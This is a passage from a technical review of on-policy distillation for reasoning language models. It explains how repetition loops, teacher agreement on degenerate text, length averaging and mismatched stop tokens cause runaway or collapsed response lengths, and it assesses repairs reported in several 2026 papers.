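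Students looped more than their teachers. With greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses, while QwQ-32B, whose text it had learned from, looped in 4%. Pipis and colleagues attribute the gap to steps that the student could not learn properly. Suppose that at some point in a proof the teacher's text moves on to the right next step 70% of the time and restates a known fact 30% of the time. A student that cannot tell the right step from four wrong ones minimises its training loss by dividing the 70% equally among all five, which gives each 14%. Restating the fact still has 30%, so it becomes the most likely option. Under greedy decoding, the student then restates the fact every time it reaches this point, where the teacher would have moved on. The researchers reproduced this mechanism in small models that search for a path through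 a graph, but in real reasoning models they have only individual examples that fit it.

### Agreement inside a loop

In *Mismatch Matters*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how a loop changes the teacher's probabilities during on-policy distillation, using Qwen3-1.7B-Base as the student and Qwen3-8B as the teacher. Before training, 16.8% of the student's rollouts on a fixed set of math problems already contained loops, and the share grew during training.

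In one rollout, the student wrote "You are a helpful assistant." over and over. The student and teacher always had the same most likely next token, and the median KL between them was 0.0004 nats. Yu and colleagues call this *degenerate agreement*, meaning that the models match almost perfectly on each token of a response that is worthless as a whole. Fu and colleagues show a similar example with a different pair of models, both with 7 billion parameters, where the teacher's probabilities stay close to the student's on the repeated tokens.

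Yu and colleagues ran a controlled test of whether the repetition caused the agreement, which a single rollout cannot show. They took the repeating unit from each naturally occurring loop, built prefixes that contained it different numbers of times, and compared the two models on the same subsequent tokens after each prefix. With sixteen repetitions, the KL was 63 times lower. The teacher's entropy also fell, so the teacher had become more confident in the repetition. Without that measurement, the low KL could have meant that both models were uncertain in the same way.

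In a third experiment, the teacher wrote the continuation itself. Yu and colleagues selected student responses in which at least 30% of the tokens were in a repetitive stretch, cut each response 200 tokens after the repetition began, and had the teacher add 256 tokens with greedy decoding. They counted the loop as preserved if at least 80% of the different eight-token sequences in the continuation also occurred in the last 256 tokens of the shortened response. The teacher preserved the loop in 93% of cases, usually by reproducing it almost exactly.

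This selection favours well-established loops. After 200 tokens, a ten-token phrase has appeared 20 times, but a 100-token paragraph has appeared only twice. The 30% requirement also excludes most loops that the student soon escaped. The result therefore describes how the teacher responds to text deep inside a loop and gives little evidence about how it responds to the first repeated sentence.

Greedy decoding also hides how much probability the teacher gives the loop. A teacher that gives repetition a probability of 0.51 at every token and one that gives it 0.999 will both repeat forever. A teacher that gives each token of the loop a probability of 0.998 would never leave it under greedy decoding, but with sampling it would leave within 256 tokens about 40% of the time. The tests with controlled prefixes are better evidence about training because they use the models' full probabilities,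 which determine the student's score.

Pipis and colleagues ran a similar test and got the opposite result. OpenThinker3-1.5B had restated the same fact in different words several times before entering a word-for-word loop. The researchers cut its response just before that loop and had QwQ-32B continue, again with greedy decoding. QwQ-32B made substantial progress on the problem and did not loop. This is one example with a much larger teacher, but the position of the cut probably explains part of the difference. Just before a loop starts, a teacher may still give more probability to text that avoids it, then give more to the loop a few hundred tokens later.

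Repeated text can be fluent, so a check for fluency would miss some failures, including two by a student that Yu and colleagues trained. Asked about the domain of log x², the student wrote a fluent paragraph on the subject and repeated it 399 times until it reached the limit of 31,744 tokens. In another response, it found the correct answer early, then kept inventing and solving new subproblems in the format of the prompt, and wrote "I hope it is correct" 149 times.

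### Why a teacher that rarely loops can favour one

A teacher may seldom loop because it is very unlikely to start a loop, even if it would be likely to continue one. During on-policy distillation, the student starts the loop, and the teacher only assigns probabilities to what follows.

In another invented example, the student enters a loop with a token to which it gives a probability of 0.2 and the teacher 0.001. That token scores −5.3. The student then writes 7,000 more tokens in the loop, which add about −2.1 in total if their average divergence is 0.0003 per token, as in the earlier example. Because only one of the 7,001 tokens receives a heavy penalty, the average score over the whole response is −0.001 per token, which would normally indicate a student that matches its teacher almost perfectly.

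High confidence that a loop will continue can even be correct. Suppose that one text in 1,000 repeats a phrase forever, and that every other text repeats it with probability 0.3 at each opportunity. Each repetition multiplies the odds that the text is the endless kind by 1/0.3, or about 3.3. After one repetition the text is still almost certainly ordinary, but the probability that it is endless rises to 58% after six and 99.4% after ten. A model that predicts text well should therefore expect the loop to continue, even though it almost never produces such a text from the beginning.

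Pipis and colleagues observed this effect in their graph task. They changed the training data so that one example in 1,000 was an endless loop between two points. The longer the resulting model had been looping, the closer its probability of going back to the start came to 1. Without those examples, the probability stayed roughly constant. They suggest that a few highly repetitive documents in pretraining data could have the same effect on a large model. Later reinforcement learning on the teacher's own responses may do little to remove the effect, because a teacher that rarely enters a loop gets little training in leaving one.

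### Mistakes that do not repeat

Text that follows a wrong sign or a misread condition is less predictable than text in a loop, so the teacher can more easily give it low probability. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trajectory-Refined Distillation* that after such a mistake, the teacher's probability is split between tokens that continue the faulty argument consistently and tokens such as "Wait" or "Actually" that begin a correction.

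The student may learn little from the second part, because reverse KL weights each token by the student's own probability. Take a position with only two options, to continue or to write "Wait". Let w be the student's probability for "Wait" and v the teacher's. The average push on the student's preference for "Wait" (strictly, on the difference between the two options' raw scores before the model converts them to probabilities) is

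w(1 − w) · [log(v/w) − log((1 − v)/(1 − w))]

If the teacher gives "Wait" a probability of 0.4 and the student gives it 0.2, the push is 0.157. If the student gives it only 0.01, the models disagree much more, but the push falls to 0.041. It falls because of the factor w(1 − w), which is small when the student rarely samples "Wait", the token that would receive a positive score. The reverse KL in the second case is 0.46, so the problem differs from a loop, where the KL is close to zero.

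A second obstacle is that a correction takes many tokens, but the rollout is already complete when the teacher scores it. If the student should have written "Wait" but didn't, the next prefix contains what it wrote instead. The teacher can favour "Wait" again at that position and at the one after, but it never scores the words that should follow "Wait". The student may therefore learn to write "Wait" without learning how to continue the correction. Jiang and colleagues derive all this for an ideal teacher, and their argument does not establish how often real teachers split their probability this way.

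A teacher therefore has its best chance to correct a mistake at the token where the mistake begins, as in the frying-pan example. Later correction requires that the teacher still give substantial probability to turning back and that the student sometimes do so. The self-distillation tests described earlier suggest that the teacher gives less probability to turning back as the faulty text grows.

In *Escaping the KL Agreement Trap in On-Policy Distillation*, Xin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use the term *low-KL agreement trap* for a lasting stretch of low KL on a prefix corrupted by an early reasoning error or repetition. In such a stretch, the teacher gives almost all its probability to continuing the error or repetition. Low KL can also mean that the student is reasoning correctly, so they propose using persistence to identify degenerate agreement. With Qwen3-8B as the teacher, they examined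 100 rollouts from early in training and 100 from near the end. More than 60% contained at least one extended low-KL stretch, and these stretches began sooner in the rollouts from early in training. After a stretch, the KL often stayed lower than it had been before. The teacher's five most likely tokens also changed from words typical of mathematical reasoning to fragments of the surrounding text.

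The 60% figure does not show that traps are common. In the setting Xin and colleagues report, the threshold for "low" is the 70th percentile of the lowest KL that recent rollouts reached, so about 70% of those rollouts fall below it by construction, whatever the quality of their text. The analysis also marks these stretches by KL alone, without separating correct responses from incorrect ones. A student that copies out a formula or works through routine arithmetic can also agree with its teacher for a long time.

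Their training results are more persuasive. Training only on the text before the low-KL stretch gave higher MATH500 accuracy than training on the stretch as well, and including the text after it lowered accuracy even more. The later tokens were therefore unhelpful on balance, even if some of the agreement was benign. The experiment does not separate loops from inherited errors, so it cannot show how much harm each caused.

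Yang and colleagues also tested inherited errors by training mostly on problems that the student found hard. They selected 904 math problems that the student, Qwen3-1.7B, got right at most 75% of the time, and used Qwen3-4B as the teacher. If the teacher corrected the student's mistakes, the student should have had the most to learn from these problems. The KL fell throughout training, but accuracy on AIME 2024 did not improve. Measured accuracy fell in all eight configurations, which varied in what they trained and how. If increases and decreases were equally likely and the results were independent, all eight would change in the same direction with a probability of 0.0078.

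That probability overstates the evidence, because the eight results are not independent. They share a student and, in most cases, a 30-problem test, so a lucky score for the untrained student would make every configuration look worse. When the researchers tested the untrained student three times, it scored 46.7%, 40.0% and 40.0%. Two of the eight configurations did not use on-policy distillation. One used a reward for correct answers without a teacher, and the other imitated reference solutions. The same training program improved a much smaller student on easier arithmetic problems, from 43.6% to 48.2%, so a software fault is unlikely. But because both the models and the difficulty of the problems were different, that comparison does not show that the student's faulty prefixes caused the failure on the hard set.

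## How training turns rare repetition into runaway length

One looping rollout does little damage because each training step uses many rollouts, but the effects can build up over many steps. The student's sampling determines which prefixes the teacher scores, the scores change the student, and the changed student writes the next batch. If an update makes loops slightly more likely, the next batch contains more looping text, which has more influence on the following update.

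Luo, Chuang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying OPD*, describe this feedback by splitting the update in two. Let f be the share of sampled positions that lie in repetitive text. Then

update = (1 − f) · (average update from ordinary positions) + f · (average update from repetitive positions)

Training on a fixed dataset never changes f, but in on-policy distillation f depends on the student. Token-level training doesn't account for a token's effect on later prefixes, so it doesn't penalize updates for raising f.

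### Three training runs that collapsed

In three runs, Luo and colleagues distilled the teacher R1-Distill-7B into Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and the teacher OpenThinker3-7B into Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They first used supervised fine-tuning on 33,000 solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, then on-policy distillation on 13,000 other problems, with 64 problems per step and four rollouts per problem.

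The researchers tracked the truncation rate, which is the share of rollouts that hit the length limit without a stop token, and a repetition rate based on compression. They compressed the last 10,000 characters of each long response with zlib, a standard compression program, and counted the response as repetitive if the text shrank more than tenfold. Repetitive text shrinks this much because the program can store a phrase once and then refer back to it.

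The test is strict. If ordinary solution text compresses to a third of its size, 3,000 characters of it fill the 1,000 bytes that the test allows, so a response would count only if a loop took up most of its last 10,000 characters. The test would mostly miss restatements in different words.

In all three runs, accuracy on the MATH500 validation problems rose gradually at first and the repetition rate stayed near zero. Truncation was already common, at about 50% of rollouts for the 1.5B student and 23% for the 7B student. Then, within about 30 steps, the truncation rate rose to nearly 100% and the repetition rate to between 30% and 60%. Both rates jumped on MATH500 at almost the same step, and accuracy there fell sharply. Both rates stayed high afterwards.

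The students scored no better than models that had never been through distillation. The 1.5B student of R1-Distill-7B averaged 28.0% on six mathematics benchmarks, against 31.9% for the same base model after supervised fine-tuning on all 46,000 solutions. The 7B student of OpenThinker3-7B averaged 43.8%, against 44.1%.

Nearly every rollout reached the limit, but at most 60% counted as repetitive. The test may have missed some of the others because they started looping too late or varied their wording. Others may have failed to stop without looping, which can happen when the student and teacher end their responses with different stop tokens. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *When EOS Tokens Disagree* that this mismatch alone can drive responses to the length limit, although in one of their runs the length rose again late in training after they had corrected the mismatch.

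### Why the jump is abrupt

A sudden collapse can happen without feedback, so it doesn't prove that feedback is at work. Suppose that a student in a loop continues it with the same probability at every token. If that probability is 0.99, the student will almost certainly leave the loop within 7,000 tokens. At 0.999, it has a 0.09% chance of still looping after 7,000 tokens, and at 0.9999 the chance is 50%. An increase of less than 0.001 can therefore turn a loop that almost always ends early into one that often runs to the length limit. The truncation rate could jump even if training raised this probability at a steady pace.

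Because looping responses are longer, they also account for a larger share of a batch's tokens than of its responses. In another invented batch, a normal response has 1,500 tokens, while a looping one has 8,000, of which 7,000 are repetitive. If one response in ten loops, about a third of all tokens in the batch are repetitive.

### How much of the update repetition supplies

Luo and colleagues also compared the teacher advantage on repetitive and ordinary tokens. Repetitive tokens had the larger average advantage throughout training, but they were too rare to matter before the collapse. Afterward, they made up roughly 30% of all tokens, and their average advantage was about 4 to 9 times that of ordinary tokens.

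If a repetitive token has r times the weight of an ordinary one, repetitive tokens supply r·f / (r·f + 1 − f) of the total. The table gives this share for several values of f and r.

| Repetitive share of tokens (f) | Share of update, r = 4 | Share of update, r = 6 | Share of update, r = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| 1% | 3.9% | 5.7% | 8.3% |
| 10% | 31% | 40% | 50% |
| 30% | 63% | 72% | 79% |

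With six times the weight per token, repetition grows from a negligible part of the update to almost three quarters of it. The calculation assumes that r stays constant, that a token's weight depends only on the size of its advantage, and that updates from different tokens neither cancel nor reinforce one another.

The assumption about weight is the most doubtful. Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) show in *When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers* that a sampled token's probability barely changes when it is already close to 1, even if the advantage is large. In their analysis of a single prefix, the change is proportional to the advantage times p(1 − p)², within a factor of two, where p is the student's probability for the token. The gradient with respect to the raw scores behind these probabilities shrinks roughly in proportion to 1 − p. For the same advantage, a loop token with p = 0.99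 therefore has about one fiftieth of the gradient of an ordinary token with p = 0.50. Even with six times the advantage, it has only 0.12 times the weight, so loop tokens that make up 30% of the total supply about 5% of the update instead of 72%.

However, a loop repeats the same few phrases hundreds of times, so their gradients may point in similar directions and add up, while gradients from varied text partly cancel. The true share could therefore be well above 5%, though neither figure is a measurement.

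### The signs of the advantages

The ratio of 4 to 9 also leaves the sign of the scores unclear. Luo and colleagues describe the scores in repetitive text as large and positive, but the average advantage over tokens that the student samples from its own distribution can exceed zero only by chance.

Suppose the ratio is 4 and repetitive tokens make up 30% of the total. If repetitive tokens have an average advantage of +4, the overall average is +1.9 when ordinary tokens average +1, and +0.5 when they average −1. Both cases break the rule. The rule holds if ordinary tokens average −1 and repetitive tokens average −4, but repetitive tokens then have the lower advantage.

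No choice of signs fits, so the measurement must differ from this ideal case in some way. The sampler may have left out very improbable tokens, which are often the most heavily penalised, or the averages may have weighted all responses equally regardless of length. It is safer to treat the ratio as a rough indication that repetitive text scored better than as an exact multiplier.

A positive average score for repetitive tokens alone would not be surprising. Suppose the student continues a loop with probability 0.80 and the teacher with probability 0.90. Continuing then scores +0.12 and leaving scores −0.69, so the student's average score is −0.04. But a token counts as part of a repetitive stretch only if the student continued the loop, so every token in that group scores +0.12.

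### Why loops grow although the models agree

Whether training leaves a loop alone depends on how far the loop has developed. The models agree almost perfectly inside an established loop, so training may have little effect there.

While a loop is forming, the student and teacher still assign different probabilities to continuing it. The next table uses invented probabilities for continuing or leaving a loop. The last column shows the average push on the student's preference for continuing, calculated with the same formula as in the earlier example of a student that could write "Wait".

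| Situation | Student's probability of continuing | Teacher's probability of continuing | Advantage of continuing | Advantage of leaving | Average push towards continuing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher less inclined to repeat | 0.60 | 0.30 | −0.69 | +0.56 | −0.30 |
| Teacher more inclined to repeat | 0.80 | 0.90 | +0.12 | −0.69 | +0.13 |
| Close to agreement | 0.990 | 0.995 | +0.005 | −0.69 | +0.007 |
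| Full agreement | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the teacher's probability of repeating rises faster than the student's and overtakes it, training teaches the student to repeat. Luo and colleagues found that when responses suddenly lengthened, both models' average log-probabilities rose, and the teacher's rose more. That raised the average advantage, but it does not prove that the teacher overtook the student, because the average also rises when a penalty shrinks, for example from −0.30 to −0.02. A higher average advantage does not indicate better answers either. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation*, a separate 2026 paper, reports average advantages that kept rising as accuracy dropped.

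When the teacher and student fully agree on a loop, training pushes it neither up nor down. Training still pushes on ordinary text, whose scores may be mostly negative, as Fu and colleagues found early in training. Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* that when most scores are negative, training mainly lowers probabilities by different amounts, with weaker downward pressure where scores are less negative.

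A short derivation shows what this means for a token with a score of zero. When the student samples a token, the update moves that token's raw score by its advantage times one minus its probability. It moves every other token's raw score by the same advantage times minus that other token's probability. Averaged over everything the student might sample, the push on a token with student probability p and advantage A is

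push = p · (A − average advantage at that prefix)

The average advantage is negative wherever the models differ, so a token with zero advantage is above average there and receives a positive push. Zero advantage is neutral only where the models also agree on all the alternative tokens. They do agree deep inside a loop, but they may not where the loop begins.

Suppose, for example, that the student can restate an earlier sentence, take an unpromising route or take the right next step.

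| Option | Student probability | Teacher probability | Advantage | Change in student probability, per unit of step size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restate the sentence | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | +0.057 |
| Take the unpromising route | 0.60 | 0.30 | −0.69 | −0.085 |
| Take the right step | 0.10 | 0.40 | +1.39 | +0.027 |

The teacher gives restatement the same probability as the student does, yet restatement gains twice as much probability as the right step because it started out more likely. With enough further updates at this prefix, its probability would return to 0.30. Until then, the student restates itself more often, and each restatement makes another one more likely.

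The gain may last longer if the student almost never samples the right step. Zhang and colleagues simulated repeated updates at a single prefix where the student and teacher differed greatly. The student's most likely token gradually lost probability to other tokens, while the teacher's most likely token stayed near zero. In a real model, the lost probability might go to copying, but this is a guess because the simulation contained no text.

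Large penalties on ordinary tokens may matter more than small rewards for loops. Yu and colleagues found that the 1% of tokens with the most negative scores supplied nearly half of the total gradient in their training. Because all positions share the same parameters, those penalties also change the student's behaviour at other positions. Zhang and colleagues compared each token's advantage with the change in its probability after an update. The two had the same sign almost every time when the update included only one position, but only about half the time in normal training. A positive advantage on loop tokens is therefore weak evidence that training made those tokens more likely.

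### Evidence that training on long responses sustains the collapse

Several groups have found that repetition grows during training. In Yu and colleagues' training, the share of looping rollouts on a fixed set of prompts rose from 16.8% to 48.4%. Cui and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with Qwen3-4B as the teacher and a limit of about 8,000 tokens. On AIME problems from 2024 to 2026, severe repetition rose from 4.2% to 38.0% of responses, and truncation rose from 4.1% to 99.4%. The teacher's own responses had no severe repetition, and only 2.1% hit the limit. *SimpleOPD* (2026) reports rising truncation and repetition in larger students too, including one with 35 billion parameters.

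These measurements show that repetition grows during training, but not why. Before any training, Cui and colleagues sampled responses from the student and sorted them into ten groups by average teacher advantage. The groups with higher advantages contained more long, truncated and repetitive responses. The preference that Luo and colleagues observed during training was therefore present before training began, at least in this pair. Cui and colleagues also tested a different pair, with JustRL-1.5B teaching R1-Distill-1.5B, in which higher advantages went with shorter and more accurate responses. That student showed no severe repetition before or after training, and its accuracy rose from 20.9% to 37.1%.

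They then repeated the failing run but ignored the loss on every response that reached the length limit. If training on such responses sustains the collapse, removing them should stop it. The two runs were similar at first, while long responses were still rare. Later, the original run collapsed permanently, but the modified run recovered. Its average accuracy on four competition sets was 13.2%, compared with 10.2% for the original, even though only about 10% of the sampled responses still contributed to training.

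This is the best evidence for the feedback loop, because Cui and colleagues changed one link in it and the outcome changed. However, the experiment concerns long responses in general, and they removed whole responses, including any sound text before the repetition began. So it cannot show whether the harm came from the repetitive positions, as Luo and colleagues argue, or from other positions in the same responses.

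It also leaves open what started the repetition. With the same student and a Qwen3-8B teacher, Zhang and colleagues traced the collapse to a stop-token mismatch, and the collapse disappeared when they removed the mismatch. Feedback may therefore amplify repetition that something else started.

### Whether the failure is specific to on-policy distillation

Luo and colleagues call the collapse specific to on-policy distillation and distinct from the length bias of GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method. GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, based on whether the final answer is correct. It has no teacher to score repetitive tokens higher, so the mechanism they propose cannot operate there in the same form. They also argue that the instability is intrinsic to on-policy training, because the teacher and the loss formula did not change during the collapse.

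Other training runs have failed in similar ways, though not necessarily by the same mechanism. *When Sparse Reward Meets Dense Distillation* (2026) describes a run on simple arithmetic word problems that combined a reward for correct answers with teacher feedback. The reward's gradient was about 10,000 times as large as the teacher's. The student, Llama-3.2-1B, wrote steadily longer responses that kept rechecking a finished answer, and its reward fell to 0.072. In Luo and colleagues' runs, by contrast, responses lengthened abruptly. When the researchers rescaled the gradients so that the teacher's feedback had an effect, the reward reached 0.822, and in this case the teacher discouraged repetition. *Learning from the Self-future* (2026), which applies self-distillation to models that do not write strictly from left to right, reports that training sometimes collapsed after its best performance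 and notes that reinforcement learning often does the same.

On-policy distillation can also run without the collapse. In *When Clipping Reverses Correction*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained four pairs of self-distillation runs with Qwen3-4B, using forward KL, which weights the comparison by the teacher's probabilities. The runs in each pair differed only in whether the loss capped each token's contribution at 0.05. The capped runs produced 25 to 450 times as many responses that ended in a loop as the uncapped runs, which never had more than two among the 30 responses in a step.

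The cap can reverse the correction that the teacher should provide. Suppose the teacher would leave a loop with probability 0.30 and the student with probability 0.10. Leaving then contributes 0.30 · log(0.30/0.10), or 0.33, to the loss, which is above the cap. The cap replaces this term with a constant, so the loss no longer pushes the student towards leaving. The term for continuing still shrinks as the student continues more often, so training pushes the student further into the loop. Measurements inside the repetitions agreed with this account. Students in the capped runs gave leaving less probability than their teachers did, while students in the uncapped runs stayed close to their teachers.

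These results show that a student can train for 200 steps on its own responses, with a fixed teacher, and almost never end in a loop. However, each configuration had only one run, and the results concern forward KL, so they do not show that reverse KL would be equally stable without a cap. Luo and colleagues' claim is best limited to the role of the teacher's token scores. Runaway length also occurs in reinforcement learning, and on-policy distillation does not always lead to it.

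## How stop tokens and length averaging distort the signal

Responses can also become too long or too short without any repetition. One possible cause is how training combines a response's token scores, because totals and averages both depend on length. Another is that the student and teacher may end their text with different tokens, in which case the teacher's scores penalise the student for stopping even when the response is complete.

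### Totals, averages and length

The table shows how the score of a 200-token response with an average teacher advantage of −0.5 changes if the student stops after 50 tokens or adds 800 tokens that each score zero.

| Response | Tokens | Total score | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 200 | −100 | −0.5 |
| Cut short | 50 | −25 | −0.5 |
| Padded | 1,000 | −100 | −0.1 |

Scoring a response by its total advantage favours short text, while scoring it by its average advantage favours padding, regardless of content. The student's expected advantage is never positive at any prefix, so each further token lowers the expected total or leaves it unchanged. *Distill Where the Student Goes* (2026), which adds a teacher penalty to reinforcement learning, notes that a summed divergence equals the average divergence times the length. With a fixed penalty weight and the same average divergence,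 a response ten times as long therefore receives ten times the penalty.

A student that matched its teacher perfectly would score zero at any length, but a weaker student can sometimes score best with an empty response. Suppose the teacher gives an immediate stop a probability of 0.0001. A student that always stops immediately then has a total score of log(0.0001), or −9.2. That is better than the total for any 200-token response that averages below −0.046 per token, and a student can average below that even when it follows its teacher quite closely.

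Gu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *MiniLLM*, ran into this problem when they distilled models that follow written instructions. Their initial update credited each token with its own score plus all later scores, and the students learned to give empty responses. Because long responses tended to have lower totals, the researchers replaced the total of the later scores with an average. For the token at position t in a response of T tokens, the credit for later scores became

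[A(t+1) + … + A(T)] / (T − t − 1)

where A is the teacher advantage. The divisor is one less than the number of scores in the sum, which makes little difference in a long response. The token's own score stays outside the average.

Gu and colleagues tested this length normalisation by distilling a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters into one with 125 million. They measured Rouge-L, the overlap between a response and a reference answer. The full method scored 24.6 on the test set. Without length normalisation it scored 14.7, well below the 23.3 that the same student scored after plain fine-tuning on human-written answers with no distillation. The divergence from the teacher still fell during training without normalisation, so the objective improved while the responses got worse.

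### One run that padded and one that stopped early

*Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* reports two runs in which the average advantage rose as accuracy fell. Both used Qwen3 models with thinking mode off and a limit of 16,384 tokens. In the first, Qwen3-4B-GRPO taught Qwen3-1.7B, and responses grew until they reached the limit. (The paper's text once calls this teacher just Qwen3-4B.) In the second, Qwen3-1.7B-GRPO taught Qwen3-1.7B-Base, and the student ended up writing only very short, safe responses, a failure known as length collapse.

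The paper plots these changes but does not give final values for the failed runs. Its results table lists an average accuracy of 28.1% on seven mathematics benchmarks for the pair that collapsed to short answers, compared with 4.5% for the untrained student and 50.2% for the teacher. A student that no longer attempts the problems could not score 28.1%, so this figure presumably comes from an earlier checkpoint or a separate run. For the pair that padded, the paper gives no accuracy for ordinary on-policy distillation. With clipped advantages, a remedy covered in a later section, that student rose from 13.4% to 45.2% on AIME 2024, so the teacher was capable of helping it.

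The paper attributes both failures to the average score. In the padded run, filler tokens dilute the negative scores of a wrong solution. If the solution has T₀ tokens and the whole response has T, then

average = (total score of the solution) / T + (T − T₀)/T · (average score of the filler)

As the response grows, the average approaches the filler's average, which is zero only if the two models agree on the filler. The paper instead concludes that the average approaches zero.

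The proposed explanation for the run with short answers is that opening phrases score better than the reasoning that follows, so stopping after the opening improves the average. It leaves out the score of the stop token, the special token that ends a response. Suppose 20 opening tokens average −0.02 and the next 480 average −0.5, which gives −0.48 for the whole response. If the student stops after the opening with probability 0.5 but the teacher gives stopping there a probability of one in a million, the stop token scores −13.1. The short response then averages −0.64, worse than the full response. If the teacher's probability were 0.01, the short response would average −0.21, and stopping early would score better.

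### Whether the average reaches the student

A more basic problem is that the training loss in *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* weights each token's gradient by that token's own advantage, not by the response's average score. A filler token with a score of zero is therefore not rewarded for raising the average, and the faulty tokens before it keep their negative scores. Padding raises the average advantage no matter why the responses grew longer, so the rising curve may be a result of the longer responses rather than their cause.

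Length can still affect training through how the software averages the loss over a batch. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, describes two common methods. Token averaging weights every token equally by dividing the summed loss by the number of tokens in the batch. Response averaging takes the mean within each response and then across responses, so every response has equal weight.

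Response averaging gives a token less weight in a longer response. *Falcon Perception-HD* (2026), a paper on training image perception models, shows that the gradient of a token with a given advantage is inversely proportional to response length. In the example above, padding cuts the weight of the 200 faulty tokens to a fifth. Training therefore corrects mistakes less strongly in long responses, although it does not reward the padding. Dividing by a fixed constant instead of the response length removes this effect.

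Token averaging gives a faulty token the same weight in long and short responses, but a few long responses can dominate the update, as *EviRover* (2026) points out for agents that take many steps.

The next table compares four ways of crediting tokens, using the original 200-token response and its padded version.

| Credit for each token | Result of adding 800 tokens that score zero | Pressure on length |
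|---|---|---|
| Own score, with token averaging | Padding scores 0 and faulty tokens keep their weight | None from the averaging |
| Own score, with response averaging | Padding scores 0 and faulty tokens have one fifth of the weight | Weaker correction of long responses |
| The response's average score | Every token scores −0.1 instead of −0.5 | Towards padding |
| Own score plus all later scores | Padding scores 0 and earlier tokens keep their totals | Towards stopping early |

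Only the third method gives padding tokens the full benefit of the diluted average. If the student writes the original and padded responses equally often, their mean credit is −0.3. The padded response is 0.2 above that mean and the original is 0.2 below, so training shifts probability towards padding. MiniLLM's normalisation has only part of this effect, because tokens before the padding benefit from the diluted average but the padding tokens are credited only with what follows them.

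The loss in *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* matches one of the first two methods, but the formula doesn't show which. The paper's explanation of the padded run is therefore unproven. Its explanation of the short answers is even weaker, because token-level training scores the stop token directly. If the teacher would rarely stop after an opening phrase, training heavily penalizes the student for stopping there. The paper does not report the teacher's stop probabilities, which could settle the question.

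Token-level training does have a different effect on length, which comes from ignoring later scores. Yang and colleagues in *When EOS Tokens Disagree* compared it with the full sequence-level update at a fixed prefix. ("EOS" stands for "end of sequence", another name for a stop token.) Let p be the student's probability of stopping. Let C be the divergence that the student can expect after its next token, counting zero if that token ends the response. The token-level update then lacks an upward push on the stop token's raw score equal to

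missing push = p · C

Neither factor can be negative, so the token-level update never favours stopping more than the sequence-level update does. Suppose the student would stop with probability 0.2 and the teacher with probability 0.1, and continuing would lead to a further divergence of 10. The token-level push on stopping is −0.13. C is 0.8 × 10 = 8, so the missing push is 0.2 × 8 = +1.6, and the sequence-level push is +1.47.

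This missing term is what led MiniLLM's students to give empty responses. Dropping it removes the bias towards short responses, but also the penalty for continuing into poor text. Even without the term, a token-level update can make stopping more likely when the teacher favours it.

### When the models stop with different tokens

Many language models have more than one stop token. A base model, which has only been through pretraining, usually ends text with an end-of-document token, while a model trained for conversation usually ends its reply with an end-of-turn token. In a single answer to a math problem, both tokens mark the end of the answer, but on-policy distillation treats them as unrelated.

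Yang and colleagues studied this mismatch mainly with Qwen3-1.7B-Base as the student and Qwen3-4B as the teacher. They trained for 200 steps on math problems, with 64 rollouts per step and a limit of 7,168 response tokens. The student's probability for its own stop token, measured at the last position of each rollout, fell from about 0.8 early in training to nearly zero. Meanwhile, responses grew longer and more of them reached the limit.

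In a hypothetical example, the student reaches the end of a finished answer and gives the end-of-document token a probability of 0.8, while the teacher gives that token 0.001 and puts 0.9 on the end-of-turn token instead. When the student stops, that token scores log(0.001/0.8), or −6.7, although the teacher was more likely to stop than the student. If training added up each model's probabilities for both stop tokens, the score would be log(0.901/0.8), or +0.12.

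The student could adapt by switching to the teacher's stop token, but it gives that token a probability of only about 10⁻¹¹ near the end of a response. The 200 training steps cover at most 92 million token positions. Even if the token had this probability at every position, the student would have less than a 0.1% chance of ever sampling it, so it would almost certainly never receive a score for the token it needs to learn.

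Comparing the full vocabulary at each prefix would not solve this problem, because reverse KL weights each token by the student's probability. In the invented example, the end-of-turn token has an advantage of about +25, but the average push on its raw score is only about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, compared with −0.96 for the end-of-document token. Training therefore moves probability from the end-of-document token almost entirely to tokens that continue the text. Yang and colleagues make the general argument but did not test full-vocabulary training, which requires much more computation.

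A student that cannot stop after answering has little left to write except redundant text. In one example, the student reached the correct answer after 1,094 tokens and then wrote 7,098 more, repeating a block headed "Final Answer" 704 times. In another, it had the answer after 759 tokens, began to check it with trial values, and then repeated the same trial 371 times. In both cases, the failure to stop led to the repetition, whereas in repetition-driven inflation the loop keeps the response going.

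### Four repairs

Yang and colleagues tested four corrections on the Qwen3 pair.

| Correction | What it changes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accept both stop tokens during sampling | Either token ends a rollout, but the scores stay the same | Almost the same growth in length as without it |
| Move the teacher's stop probability | The student's usual stop token receives the teacher's total probability for all stop tokens | Length and truncation much closer to the teacher's |
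| Merge the stop tokens | Both models' stop probabilities are totals over all stop tokens | Similar improvement |
| Allow only one stop token | The teacher's stop probability moves as above, and the student can no longer sample the other stop tokens | Similar improvement |

Accepting both stop tokens fails because the student almost never samples the teacher's and is still penalized for its own stop token. The other three corrections change that penalty, and the student's stop probability no longer collapses. The earlier *Trust-Region Behavior Blending for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) merged the stop tokens of its two models before sampling and before computing the KL. Fu and colleagues left problematic special tokens out of the loss.

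Merging also helped with Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, where Yang and colleagues again paired a base student with a post-trained teacher. Without merging, the student's total stop probability fell to nearly zero in both families. The Gemma student and teacher have the same list of stop tokens in their settings but tend to use different tokens from it, so comparing the settings would not have revealed the mismatch. Even with merging, the Llama student's responses remained much longer than its teacher's.

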